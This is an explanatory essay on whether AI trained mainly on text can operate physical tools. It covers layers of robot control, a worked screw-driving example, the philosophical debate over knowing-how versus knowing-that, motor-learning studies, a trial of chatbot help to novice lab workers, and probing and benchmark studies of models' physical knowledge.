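# Can an AI learn to operate weapons and physical tools from text? Physical skill, training data and the embodiment gap in robotics

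## What the question asks and how a robot is controlled

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue a piece of text by training on an enormous body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The training material includes repair manuals, engineering textbooks, forum threads and computer code, so a chatbot can explain in reasonable detail how to hang a door or replace a tap washer. Engineers now connect language models to robots, which are machines that sense their surroundings and move. This raises the question of whether an AI that learned mainly from text could operate physical things such as a screwdriver, a drone or a firearm.

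The answer depends on what "text-based data" means. On the strict reading, it means only written material, including code and tables of numbers, and a model trained on this alone is a text-only model. A looser reading covers the training data of most chat and agent models in use today, which learned mostly from text but also from images and perhaps other data. These are called general-purpose models, and they were not built to control robots. The difference matters for physical work because a photograph of a screw head shows which way the slot points, a detail that a sentence about screws usually leaves out. Neither reading includes recordings of robots in motion.

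"Operate" is even looser. It can mean describing a procedure correctly, which is useful even without touching the tool. It can also mean writing the software that controls a machine, or giving orders to a machine that already moves well. In the most demanding sense, it means driving the joints directly, moment by moment. A quadcopter with an autopilot keeps itself level, so telling it to fly to the gate is far easier than setting the speed of each rotor. There is a similar divide in human skill, because skilled workers have tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words.

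Researchers who connect language models to robots have to choose among these readings. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gave models several kinds of access to the same machines. A model could set motor torques (turning forces) itself, write a control program in Python, send high-level commands to a ready-made controller, or train a new controller by trial and error. A model's control interface is the kind of command it may give a robot. Its embodiment is the body it acts through, including the body's joints, sensors, size and strength. The embodiment gap is the difference between what a model can state about a task and what it can do through a body. The gap has three parts, which concern data, the body and feedback.

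### What pretraining gives a language model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the sum of −log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t. The formula doesn't refer to motors or wood, but a model predicts the next line of a carpentry manual better if its parameters hold some facts about carpentry.

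GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, as Lee recounts in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026). It could translate or answer trivia questions without separate training for either. OpenAI needed two more years to develop the techniques that turned this raw "base model" into a chatbot.

A language model outputs tokens, which may spell an English sentence, a Python program or a row of digits. A robot can use any of these if another program translates them into motion. Lee describes two arrangements that Google tried in 2023. PaLM-E, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images), produced commands such as "move the blue block to the left", and a second, smaller model turned these into movement. For PaLM-E's successor, RT-2, Google dropped the smaller model. RT-2 took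 a camera image and an instruction and produced a string like "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", in which the numbers specified a position, a rotation and an opening width for the robot's gripper. RT-2 then received a new image and produced the next string. A simple task could take dozens of rounds.

A language model can output numbers as easily as words, so the form of the output is not an obstacle. The hard part is producing the right numbers for a particular robot's body quickly enough to be useful.

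### From a plan to a motor

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by motorised joints, with an end effector, such as a gripper, hand or tool, at its end. *Modern Robotics*, a standard textbook (Lynch and Park, 2017), defines a robot's degrees of freedom as the smallest number of continuous coordinates needed to fix the position of every point on it. A door has one, the angle of its hinge. A coin lying flat on a table has three, two for its position and one for the direction it faces, and a rigid object moving freely in space has six. The machines in the tests by Berman and colleagues included an arm with seven, a four-legged robot with 12 and a humanoid with 29.

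Such a body usually has layers of control, each of which turns a coarse command into a finer one. Designs differ a lot, and some merge two layers or skip one. The rates here are in hertz (Hz), or times per second.

| Layer | What it works out | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task plan | The steps and their order | Once per task, or whenever something goes wrong |
| Target positions | Where the end effector should be next | About 2 to 30 Hz |
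| Inverse kinematics | The joint angles that put it there | As often as new targets arrive, or faster |
| Joint control | The torque for each joint | About 50 to 1,000 Hz, sometimes more |
| Motor control | The electric current that yields the torque | Thousands of Hz |

The upper layers can run slowly because the lower ones keep working between their commands. In *HALO* (2026), a control system for a humanoid that works alongside a person, the planner lays out a path once, at the start. A middle layer issues a movement command twice a second. The layer below holds each command constant for half a second while running at 50 Hz to keep the robot balanced and on course.

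Target positions are often given as small moves. The robot arm in *Muninn* (2026) receives a new move every 50 milliseconds, made up of three numbers for a shift in space, three for a turn, and one to open or close the gripper.

A robot's motors turn its joints, so a command to move the gripper five millimetres to the left must be converted into joint angles. Inverse kinematics calculates the angles that put the gripper at a target position. The reverse calculation is easy, since a given set of joint angles puts the gripper in exactly one place. Lynch and Park explain that inverse kinematics may have several solutions or none. Take a flat arm with two links of lengths a and b and a target at distance r from the shoulder. The elbow must bend by an angle φ with cos φ = (r² − a² − b²) / 2ab. If both links are 30 cm long and the target is 30 cm away, the cosine is −0.5 and the elbow can bend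 by 120 degrees to either side. If the target is 70 cm away, the formula gives a cosine above 1, so there is no solution, because the arm can reach only 60 cm.

Joint control then has to move the joints to their target angles. A common rule, which *EquivDP3* (2026) uses on a humanoid, is τ = K_p(q_target − q) + K_d(q̇_target − q̇), where τ is the torque, q the measured joint angle and q̇ its speed. The first term pulls the joint towards the target angle like a spring, and the second reduces the difference between the joint's speed and its target speed. The constants K_p and K_d set the strength of each term.

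Lynch and Park give hundreds to a few thousand hertz as the usual rate for a robot controller. At a lower level, the motor's own electronics may measure and correct the current in the windings, since current is proportional to torque. *Real-time quintic Hermite interpolation for robot trajectory execution* describes bypassing the standard controller on one industrial arm to reach this servo level at 10,000 Hz.

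A manufacturer can open several of these layers to outside commands. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, the documentation for an arm common in laboratories, lists five kinds of command a user can send, each at 1,000 Hz: torques, joint positions, joint speeds, end-effector positions and end-effector speeds. A user who sends torques takes on the work of nearly every layer in the table, while one who sends end-effector positions can leave the joint angles to Franka's software.

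### Sensing and feedback

All the lower layers use sensor data. A robot's sense of its own posture and motion is called proprioception. On the humanoid in *HuG* (2026), it comes from joint encoders that measure angles, an inertial sensor that measures acceleration and rotation, and signals that indicate contact. Cameras capture the robot's surroundings, and a force sensor at the wrist can measure how hard the end effector presses on something.

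Open-loop control ignores such readings. The controller sends a prepared series of commands without checking whether the body follows them. In practice, as Lynch and Park note, position errors accumulate. Closed-loop control measures the result of each action and corrects the next one. Lynch and Park's simplest example sets a joint's speed in proportion to its remaining error, θ̇ = K_p(θ_target − θ). For a fixed target, the error then shrinks as e^(−K_p·t). If K_p is 10 per second, the error falls to 37% of its starting value in 0.1 seconds and to about 2% in 0.4 seconds.

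A larger K_p moves the joint faster, but it needs fresh readings. When the joint moves far between two measurements, the controller corrects an error that no longer exists, and the joint can start to swing out of control. The low layers must therefore run fast, which puts language models at an obvious disadvantage. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot up in real time takes about 83 corrections a second. The chat models they used gave 0.2 to 0.4 answers a second without extended reasoning, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. This delay is less of a problem for an arm bolted to a table than for a robot on two legs, because the arm can wait for its next command without falling over.

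A policy is the program or neural network that turns what a robot senses into its next action. It can be a few lines of hand-written code, or it can be learned from human demonstrations or from trial and error with a numerical reward. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of learned policies. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy made by training a vision-language model further on robot data until it outputs motions in response to camera images and an instruction. RT-2 was the first model to be called a VLA.

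The VLA in *StairVLA* (2026) takes in an instruction, two camera views and eight numbers describing the robot's own state. It outputs a seven-number movement of the end effector, which inverse kinematics converts into joint targets. The VLA in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) outputs joint targets directly, ten sets at a time, enough for a third of a second of motion. Working in batches saves computing time but makes the robot slower to react to what the cameras see. While the arm in *StairVLA* carries out a batch, its joints still run in closed loop, but new camera images can't change its course until the batch is finished. The policy in *Muninn* instead plans a short stretch of motion, carries out only the first move and plans again.

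### Driving a screw into a board

Driving a single wood screw uses all the layers of control. Suppose a seven-joint arm carries a powered screwdriver as its end effector, with a camera above the bench and a force sensor at the wrist. A clamp holds a softwood board marked in pencil, and the instruction is to drive a No. 8 screw in at the mark.

The task plan needs facts, many of which are in books. *Machinerys Handbook 31st Edition* (2020) gives the pilot hole for a No. 8 screw as 5/64 inch in softwood and 3/32 inch in hardwood. Rammer (2010), in *Fastenings*, a chapter of the US Forest Service's handbook on wood, advises fitting the joint to the wood's strength along and across the grain and to the way it moves with moisture. An order of work follows from such facts: drill the hole, fetch a screw, set it upright in the hole, drive it, and stop. Books can't settle other questions, because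 they concern the particular board on the bench. *Implementation and Evaluation of multimodal input/output channels for task-based industrial robot programming* (2015) lists what remains uncertain when a person sets up a robot to drive a screw: whether somebody has already drilled the hole, how much turning force and push the job takes, and how the robot can check that the parts line up.

At the level of target positions, the robot needs the hole's location in three dimensions and the direction it points. The camera has to supply both precisely, because a 5/64-inch hole is only two millimetres wide. *A Mechanical Screwing Tool for 2-Finger Parallel Grippers* (2020) divides the job into alignment, joining, insertion and fastening, and each stage needs its own series of targets. The screw must first be held above the hole on the same axis, then touch it, then sink as it turns, with the tool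 following it down.

Inverse kinematics converts each of those targets into seven joint angles. The arm has one more joint than it needs to reach a given position and direction, so it can usually reach each target in a range of postures. A good posture keeps the elbow clear of the clamp and lets the arm push down over the full length of the screw. To calculate the angles, the software needs exact measurements of the arm and the driver on its end, along with the current joint angles.

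Joint and motor control is the most delicate part, because the screwdriver must press as well as turn. Lynch and Park point out that a robot cannot set both its motion and its force in the same direction. If it fixes one, the surroundings determine the other. Here the controller would fix the bit's sideways position, to keep it on the screw's axis, and regulate the force along that axis.

Mironov, Altamirano and colleagues (2018), in *Haptics of Screwing and Unscrewing for its Application in Smart Factories*, measured how hard ten people pushed and twisted as they drove small machine screws into plastic. People pushed in proportion to the torque, which kept the bit from slipping out of the screw head. For cross-head screws the ratio averaged 106 newtons per newton-metre, though it varied widely. At that ratio, a person applying 0.2 newton-metres of torque pushes with about 21 newtons, roughly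 the weight of two kilograms. The numbers would be different for wood. People stopped when they felt the torque rise as the screw head met the surface. The group's prototype robot had no torque limit, so it kept turning and ruined the thread.

Factory machines use explicit limits to control when they stop. The screwdriving program in *PyScrew* (2025), a collection of industrial screwdriving data, has four phases: finding the thread, driving in, pre-tightening and final tightening. Driving in covers 1,400 degrees, just under four turns, with the torque capped at 1.2 newton-metres. In the final phase, the machine slows to 40 turns a minute and the target torque is 1.4 newton-metres, with limits of 1.2 and 1.6. At that speed, a controller that reads the torque a thousand times a second gets a reading about every quarter of a degree. If it read the torque only every 2.5 to 5 seconds, the pace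 of the chat models above, the driver would make between one and a half and three and a half turns between readings.

The robot then has to check that the screw is in. In *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (2020), the robot counted a screw as fastened if the motor had stopped turning and a pressure sensor indicated that the screw had stayed in place when the tool withdrew. *AURSAD* (2021), a dataset of normal and faulty screwdriving, includes a case where the driver fails to pick up a screw and, because nothing detects this in time, goes through the whole routine without one. With a closed loop at the planning level as well as at the joints, the robot would have detected the empty bit from its sensor readings and gone back a step to fetch another screw.

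## Knowing how to do something and knowing facts about it

A carpenter can learn from reading that a No. 8 screw needs a 5/64-inch pilot hole in softwood, but reading can't teach her to keep the driver bit seated in a turning screw. Philosophers call her knowledge of the hole size "knowing that" and her ability to drive the screw "knowing how".

The modern debate about the difference goes back to the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle and his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle rejected what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing truths about it. He thought people can learn a fact by being told it once but need practice to learn a procedure: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*). Pretraining on books and web pages looks like being told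 a very large number of facts, so if Ryle is right, it may leave a model that knows a lot about physical tasks but performs them clumsily.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle's best-known argument is a regress. Suppose a carpenter can drive a screw well only if she first considers a true rule, such as "press harder as the screw tightens". She can consider the rule well or badly, since she may think of it in time or only after the bit has slipped. To consider it well, she would first have to consider another rule, about when to think of pressing. That rule would require a third, and so on without end, so she could never start driving the screw. Ryle concluded that a person needs some know-how before she can use any fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* describes this as the claim that knowing how is "logically prior" to knowing that.

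The regress argument assumes that people must contemplate a fact to act on it, and critics have challenged that assumption. Carl Ginet gives the simplest of the replies collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People leaving a room turn the knob and push without formulating any proposition about doors, yet they are acting on what they know about doors. If people can use a fact automatically, the regress stops.

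Ryle's defenders answer that a person can pick the right or wrong fact for a situation, and that picking well takes intelligence even when it is automatic. *Problems with Intellectualism* raises a related objection to the later work of Jason Stanley, a leading intellectualist, arguing that automatic mechanisms don't give him an adequate account of skilled action.

In a robot, the regress ends in the hardware. The joint control rule in the previous section multiplies the joint's error by a constant to get a torque. The processor does the multiplication without looking up a rule about how to multiply. A machine can therefore turn a written rule into movement, but only if it can already carry out the basic operations.

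### Knowing how as a kind of knowing that

Most philosophers took Ryle's distinction for granted for half a century. Stanley and Williamson (2001) rejected it in *Knowing How*, arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Their argument starts from grammar. "Mary knows where her piano is" means that Mary knows a true answer to the question of where it is. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form, so it should mean that she knows a true answer to the question of how she could play it. On their account, a person knows how to do something if there is some way of doing it that they know is a way they could do it.

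A swimming lesson seems to provide a counterexample. An instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this, and it is true, but he may still not know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson can reply that knowing how requires him to grasp that way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation", and that he has grasped it only as something he has watched.

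Many philosophers find this phrase obscure, and some suspect that it is just another name for Ryle's know-how. In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) wrote that the 2001 paper gives no reason to take its proposal seriously.

Carlotta Pavese, who defends a version of intellectualism, has tried to make the idea more precise by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a given system can execute. On her account, people represent a task practically when they can carry out every step in their representation of it. Whether an instruction is practical therefore depends on who receives it. "Push with 21 newtons" is a practical instruction for an arm with a force sensor and a force controller, but only a fact for a beginner with a screwdriver, who can't gauge 21 newtons.

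Early intellectualists also separated knowing how from being able. They held that a pianist who has lost her arms may still know how to play. Similarly, a text-only model with no body might know how to drive a screw. Italian has different constructions for the two ideas, and some philosophers hold that "Mario sa come nuotare" (Mario knows how one swims) can be true while "Mario sa nuotare" (Mario can swim) is false. Whether an AI can operate a tool is a question about performance, like whether Mario can swim. Intellectualists and their opponents are closer on performance than they seem, because neither side thinks that hearing a true description of swimming keeps a beginner afloat.

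### Tacit knowledge

Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, called abilities like this tacit knowledge. He held that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", a remark that appears in the *Introduction* (2014) to a book on the subject. Harry Collins of Cardiff University complains that Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is", in an extract quoted by Kiesling (2010) in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*.

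In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective. Relational tacit knowledge has not been written down, but according to Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book, people could describe it if they made the effort. An example is workers' knowledge of which drill in their workshop runs slightly off-centre. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle, and the person who has it can't describe it. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society, and nobody knows how to make it explicit. It might include a sense of how close to strangers one can fly a drone before they object.

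A model that learns from text can acquire relational knowledge once somebody writes it down. Somatic knowledge is hard to describe, but some of it can be measured. Few people could say how hard they push on a screwdriver for a given twist, but Mironov and colleagues measured it and published figures that a language model can learn. Because people usually can't write down such figures themselves, a good deal of somatic knowledge will be missing from text until somebody measures it.

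### The sceptical argument

The case against learning physical skills from text can be put in three lines:

1. A physical skill is not a body of facts.
2. Text conveys only facts.
3. So nothing can acquire a physical skill from text.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a learner might be able to work out a skill from facts even if the skill isn't itself a body of facts. For example, the formula for bending a two-link arm is a fact, and software that applies it puts the gripper in the right place. The sceptic has to start from the stronger premise that no collection of facts is enough to produce a skill. Psychologists have some evidence on this from patients who can't retain facts and from people who have had plenty of exposure to a skill but no practice.

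### Motor learning without memory

Surgeons removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of the patient H.M.'s brain to relieve his severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could form no new memories of facts or events. In an experiment reported in 1962, the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a five-pointed star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he had no memory of having done the task before. Many scientists and philosophers took this as proof that skill and factual knowledge are separate.

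Other amnesic patients have shown similar learning. The review *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes an experiment with nine patients who had this memory disorder and nine healthy controls. Participants had to keep a stylus on a metal target on a turntable spinning 45 times a minute. The patients learned the skill and kept it, although results on other motor tasks have varied.

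Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, dispute the usual lesson drawn from H.M. They point out that he received and used spoken instructions every time he did the task. They also cite an experiment in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park taught amnesic patients to use unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could guess by looking. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only because someone explained the tools to them again each day. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that a skill consists of knowledge of what to do and what they call motor acuity, the smoother and less variable movement that comes with practice.

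Stanley defended intellectualism in 2001, so it is significant that in this paper he and Krakauer, a neurologist, accept that motor acuity may not need any factual knowledge. It is still unclear how H.M. got better at the mirror task. According to *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, people's unconscious corrections work against them in mirror tasks even after a few days of training, and become more suitable only slowly.

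The sceptic's opening premise is therefore half right. Facts are not the whole of a skill, but the tool experiment shows that they can be an essential part of it. H.M. retained what he had learned through practice but forgot the instructions, whereas a text-only model has a huge stock of instructions and no motor practice.

### Watching without practice

Healthy people with good memories can be in that position too. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments, with 2,225 participants, on studying a skill without practising it. In three of them, participants watched a short video of an expert either once or 20 times in a row, and the researchers compared predicted with actual performance. The tasks were throwing one dart, doing the moonwalk, and copying the shape of a curved maze on a trackpad that reversed their movements, much like Milner's mirror.

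| Task and scoring | People | Predicted after 1 and 20 viewings | Actual after 1 and 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dart, 0 to 100 points | 193 | 34.2 and 43.6 | 26.8 and 21.2 |
| Moonwalk, rated 1 to 10 | 100 | 3.2 and 4.5 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Mirror tracing, % match | 270 | 56.4 and 67.8 | 48.1 and 49.2 |

Repeated watching raised people's expectations in every case but made no statistically significant difference to what they could do. For the maze, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was a gain of about seven percentage points.

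Only one experiment included written instructions. It asked 1,003 people online how likely they thought they were to succeed at pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes. On a scale of 1 to 7, those who watched a video of the trick 20 times rated their chances at 3.9, against 3.1 for those who watched it once. Reading instructions for a minute instead of five seconds barely changed the rating (3.1 against 3.0). Nobody tried the trick, so the experiment measured only confidence and can't show whether reading helps.

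The later experiments suggest that watching misleads people because they learn which steps to take but not how the steps feel. People who had watched juggling became less confident once they held the pins.

These results give some reason to doubt that people can learn a skill from observation alone, but they don't show that observation is useless. Kardas and O'Brien compared one viewing with 20, so they couldn't detect what people learn from the first. Someone who has watched carefully might also improve faster once practice begins, but the experiments didn't test that because participants got only one attempt.

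### Does text convey only facts?

Text can convey more than facts. Even strictly defined, it includes computer code, and a control program written in Python is a procedure that a robot can execute without being trained in it. Text also includes recorded numbers. A log of an arm's joint angles, taken every millisecond, preserves a movement in far more detail than a sentence could. Text can also record how people correct mistakes. On a repair forum, for example, one person writes that the bit keeps slipping, another suggests pressing harder, and the first reports that the screw went in. The thread records the error, the change and the result, but not the forces involved. How much of this material exists is a separate question.

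The premise also leaves out how training works. Pretraining corrects the model's predictions a little at a time, over hundreds of billions of tokens, rather than filing sentences away. This looks more like Ryle's inculcation than his imparting, and it produces abilities as well as stored facts. GPT-3 became able to translate, for example, and current models write working programs that nobody has written before, which takes more than remembering facts about programming. Ryle held that people show their grasp of a rule by acting in line with it and that reciting it isn't enough, so by his standard a language model knows how to write.

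A sceptic can accept all this and reply that the model can write because it practised writing. This is a better argument than the original one. Translation and programming both produce text, and the model was corrected on text during pretraining. Driving a screw has a physical result, and pretraining gives the model no physical feedback when the torque is wrong.

How much a model can do physically by writing depends on the robot's control interface. If the interface accepts Python code or commands such as "move five millimetres left", a model that writes well can already do part of the job, and the robot's own controller can supply the motor acuity. If it accepts only motor torques, the model has to supply the acuity as well.

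### A chatbot's help in the laboratory

The most direct test of whether text can teach a hands-on skill studied human learners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that were modelled on a virology workflow and required both dexterity and planning. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had access to the internet with chatbots blocked.

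The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the chatbot group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The chatbot group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, but no task showed a significant difference across all participants. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the chatbot group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded.

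Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. It estimates that chatbot help multiplies the chance of success on a typical similar task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest harm to more than a doubling. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with a chatbot than without one.

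The trial is weak evidence that chatbots make no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. At those rates, they calculate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence. The models date from mid-2025, with two newer ones arriving in August. Later models may help more, and Hong and colleagues caution against reading the result as a worst case for the most advanced systems.

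The small effect may reflect both a lack of tacit knowledge and wrong answers from the chatbots. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which suggests that watching someone do the work conveyed something that chat did not. But the chatbots also often gave wrong answers on a desk task that required them to analyse sequences and recommend materials, and wrong instructions can cause even a person with good manual skills to fail.

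The internet group's results are also a problem for the sceptic. Experts had expected beginners to struggle to grow cells, because people usually learn it from a mentor. But more than half of the group succeeded without a mentor or chatbot, using web pages, videos and repeated attempts. The trial can't separate what the text contributed from what the videos did.

### From people to machines

All these participants had been gripping and pouring things since childhood. They can follow an instruction such as "tilt it slightly" because they already know how to tilt things. Stanley and Krakauer argue that knowing how to begin a skilled action eventually depends on basic actions, such as grasping an object, that adults don't have to learn. A text-only model connected to motors has no such basic actions unless the robot's maker has built them in. In this respect, studies of people overestimate how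 much text could help a machine.

They underestimate it in other respects. A person who understands a formula for joint angles still can't calculate it a thousand times a second, but a robot's controller can. People must also practise for themselves, since a dancer who has learned the moonwalk can't transfer the skill to a friend. A robot's learned skill is stored in the parameters of its policy, which its owner can copy as a file to a thousand other robots of the same build without training each one.

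Such a file is an odd case in the debate about tacit knowledge, because it records a skill entirely in numbers, yet nobody can learn to dance by reading it. Collins has argued that a string of symbols means nothing until something interprets it, and here a particular robot body and its software do the interpreting. The same numbers may produce the wrong movement on an arm with longer links or a different gripper.

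## What text records about physical action and what it leaves out

Language models learn about physical work from the large amount people have written about it. Much of this writing is procedure, such as repair manuals, recipes and flight checklists. The warnings in these procedures often come from earlier mistakes. Manuals caution against overtightening screws, for example, because so many people have stripped the threads. Physics textbooks give general laws, data sheets list masses and torque limits, and engineering handbooks contain extensive measurements. Programmers have also published working control code, including code for keeping drones level and for solving inverse kinematics.

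A reader can combine written facts to calculate physical quantities that no document lists. For example, if a data sheet gives a quadcopter's mass as 1.2 kilograms, Newton's laws imply that its four rotors must produce about 11.8 newtons of thrust to hover, or about 2.9 newtons each.

### What writers leave out

Writers leave out what readers already know from using their own bodies. Manuals don't usually explain how to close your fingers around a handle. Writers also leave out tacit knowledge, which people use but struggle to put into words. When a part slides into place, the contact forces change within milliseconds, and a fitter feels a click but doesn't measure the forces. A general text also can't include details specific to one object or body, such as the slack in a particular gearbox.

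For example, published formulas involving friction often require a value that isn't in print. Engineers estimate a bolt's clamping force F from the tightening torque T and the bolt's diameter d with F = T / (K·d), where K depends mostly on friction. A 6 mm bolt tightened to 10 newton-metres clamps with about 8,300 newtons if K is 0.2, a typical value for dry steel. If oil on the thread lowers K to 0.15, the force rises to about 11,100 newtons. Handbooks give both values of K, but a mechanic can't learn from them whether a particular bolt has oil on it.

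The screwdriver job divides in a similar way:

| Part of the job | What a manual supplies | What it leaves to practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot hole | Drill size for the screw and the wood | Noticing that the drill is following the grain off the mark |
| Bit | The type and size that fit the screw head | The feel of the bit dropping into the recess |
| First turn | "Hold the screw upright" | Catching a slight tilt before the thread fixes it |
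| Pushing | "Press firmly" | How hard to press from moment to moment |
| Turning | Direction, and sometimes speed or torque | The resistance of this board, with its knots and damp patches |
| Stopping | "Until the head is flush" | Sensing the rise in torque in time to stop |
| The arm itself | Link lengths and torque limits, from the robot's data sheet | Wear, slack, and how the driver sits in the gripper today |

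Some entries can move from the right-hand column to the middle one, as the entry for pushing did when Mironov and colleagues published the ratio of push to twist. But most of the right-hand column describes one board at one moment, so a sensor would help much more than further writing.

### Maps inside a language model

Researchers can test how much a model has learned from text by asking it questions or by examining its internals with a probe. As the model processes a word, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit afterwards to predict some fact from those numbers. If it also works on examples that weren't used to fit it, the activations contain the information in an accessible form.

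Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to test whether Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta, contains a map of the world. They fed in 39,585 place names and recorded the activations A at the end of each one. They then fitted a table of weights W to predict latitude and longitude Y from the activations, by minimising ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖². The second term keeps the weights small so that the probe can't memorise the places. For the largest model, the probe's R² on new places was 0.911, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes for the year a historical figure died reached 0.835.

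The model might represent only which country each place is in, rather than a map. A probe could still learn where each country lies and put every town in the middle of its own. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted the probe with one country left out at a time. Its error on the missing country rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong spot, which they call weak evidence for a real map.

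Place names can also give clues by revealing the local language. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes placing every probe score between a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction possible from the full input. The meaningful figure is (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor). An R² of 0.6 is impressive if the floor is 0.1 but worthless if the floor is also 0.6. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on geography, and concluded that some of their claims hold while the input text largely explains others.

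Even if taken at face value, the map is most accurate where people have written the most. The largest Llama-2 model's R² was only 0.359 for places within New York City. Llama-2 is several generations old and newer models may do better, but no amount of training text describes where the screws are on a particular bench.

A robot also has to connect words such as "left" to its own coordinates. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether a model can learn such a connection from a few examples. Patel and Pavlick gave models text grids of zeros with a single 1, along with the word for the 1's position. For colours, they used numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. The largest model, GPT-3, learned the words in the examples and also applied several related words that the examples hadn't included. Patel and Pavlick suggest that text-only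 models may have enough conceptual structure to be grounded (to have their words tied to things in the world) with little extra data. However, the grid was itself text, so the model never had to find the 1 in a camera image.

### Weight, heat and hardness

A tool user needs to know about weight and hardness more than about latitude. *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called VEC (Visual and Embodied Concepts), which tests visual concepts, such as what a guitar is made of, and embodied ones, such as whether a wooden spoon is heavier than a toaster. For models that continue text, the researchers wrote pairs of opposite sentences, such as "A coin is smaller than a table" and "A coin is larger than a table". They counted the sentence to which the model assigned a higher probability as its answer, so guessing would score about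 50%.

| Model | Training data | Material | Mass | Temperature | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Text | 85.5% | 50.2% | 59.8% | 57.3% |
| BLIP-base | Text and images | 80.7% | 83.9% | 75.0% | 56.9% |

OPT-175B had more than a thousand times as many parameters as BLIP-base, yet it did no better than chance on questions about mass. In a more controlled comparison, Li and colleagues trained three small models on the same picture captions. The one also trained on the pictures averaged 64.8% on mass, temperature and hardness, while the two trained only on captions averaged about 50% and 53%. The best average in their results was 72%, which is hard to reconcile with their description of image-trained models' grasp of these properties as human-level.

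The text-only models failed even though the answers were available in writing. Li and colleagues took their hardness and temperature figures from Wikipedia. OPT either hadn't learned these figures or couldn't apply them in this format.

These scores are out of date, and a later test gives a different picture of what images add. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 30 models in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, giving 1,400 multiple-choice questions to the models that could answer them. One question asked which of four fruits has the roughest skin. Another asked whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69% right, against 86% for people. In four pairs where developers had built a vision-language model on top of a text-only one, image training added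 an average of only 2.3 percentage points. Nearly all the models did worse on visual questions than on questions about touch, sound, taste and smell, and they had particular trouble working out how something looks after it turns or folds. This is a bad sign for tool use, which involves a lot of turning, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about models from late 2026.

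Amin and Rayz (2024) argue in *Embodied Language Learning* that no amount of text or images is enough to understand weight, hardness and deformability, because that requires handling objects. This seems too strong for typical objects, since BLIP-base got most of the mass comparisons right without handling any. The argument is more convincing for individual objects. Their example is an opaque container, where lifting it reveals whether it is empty. A text-only model can learn what a full paint tin usually weighs, but someone still has to lift a particular tin to find out how heavy it is.

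### Rating words by sense and body part

Psychologists measure sensory knowledge in more detail by asking people how strongly they experience a concept, such as "flower", through each sense and through actions of each part of the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models the same questions for about 4,442 words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini from text and images.

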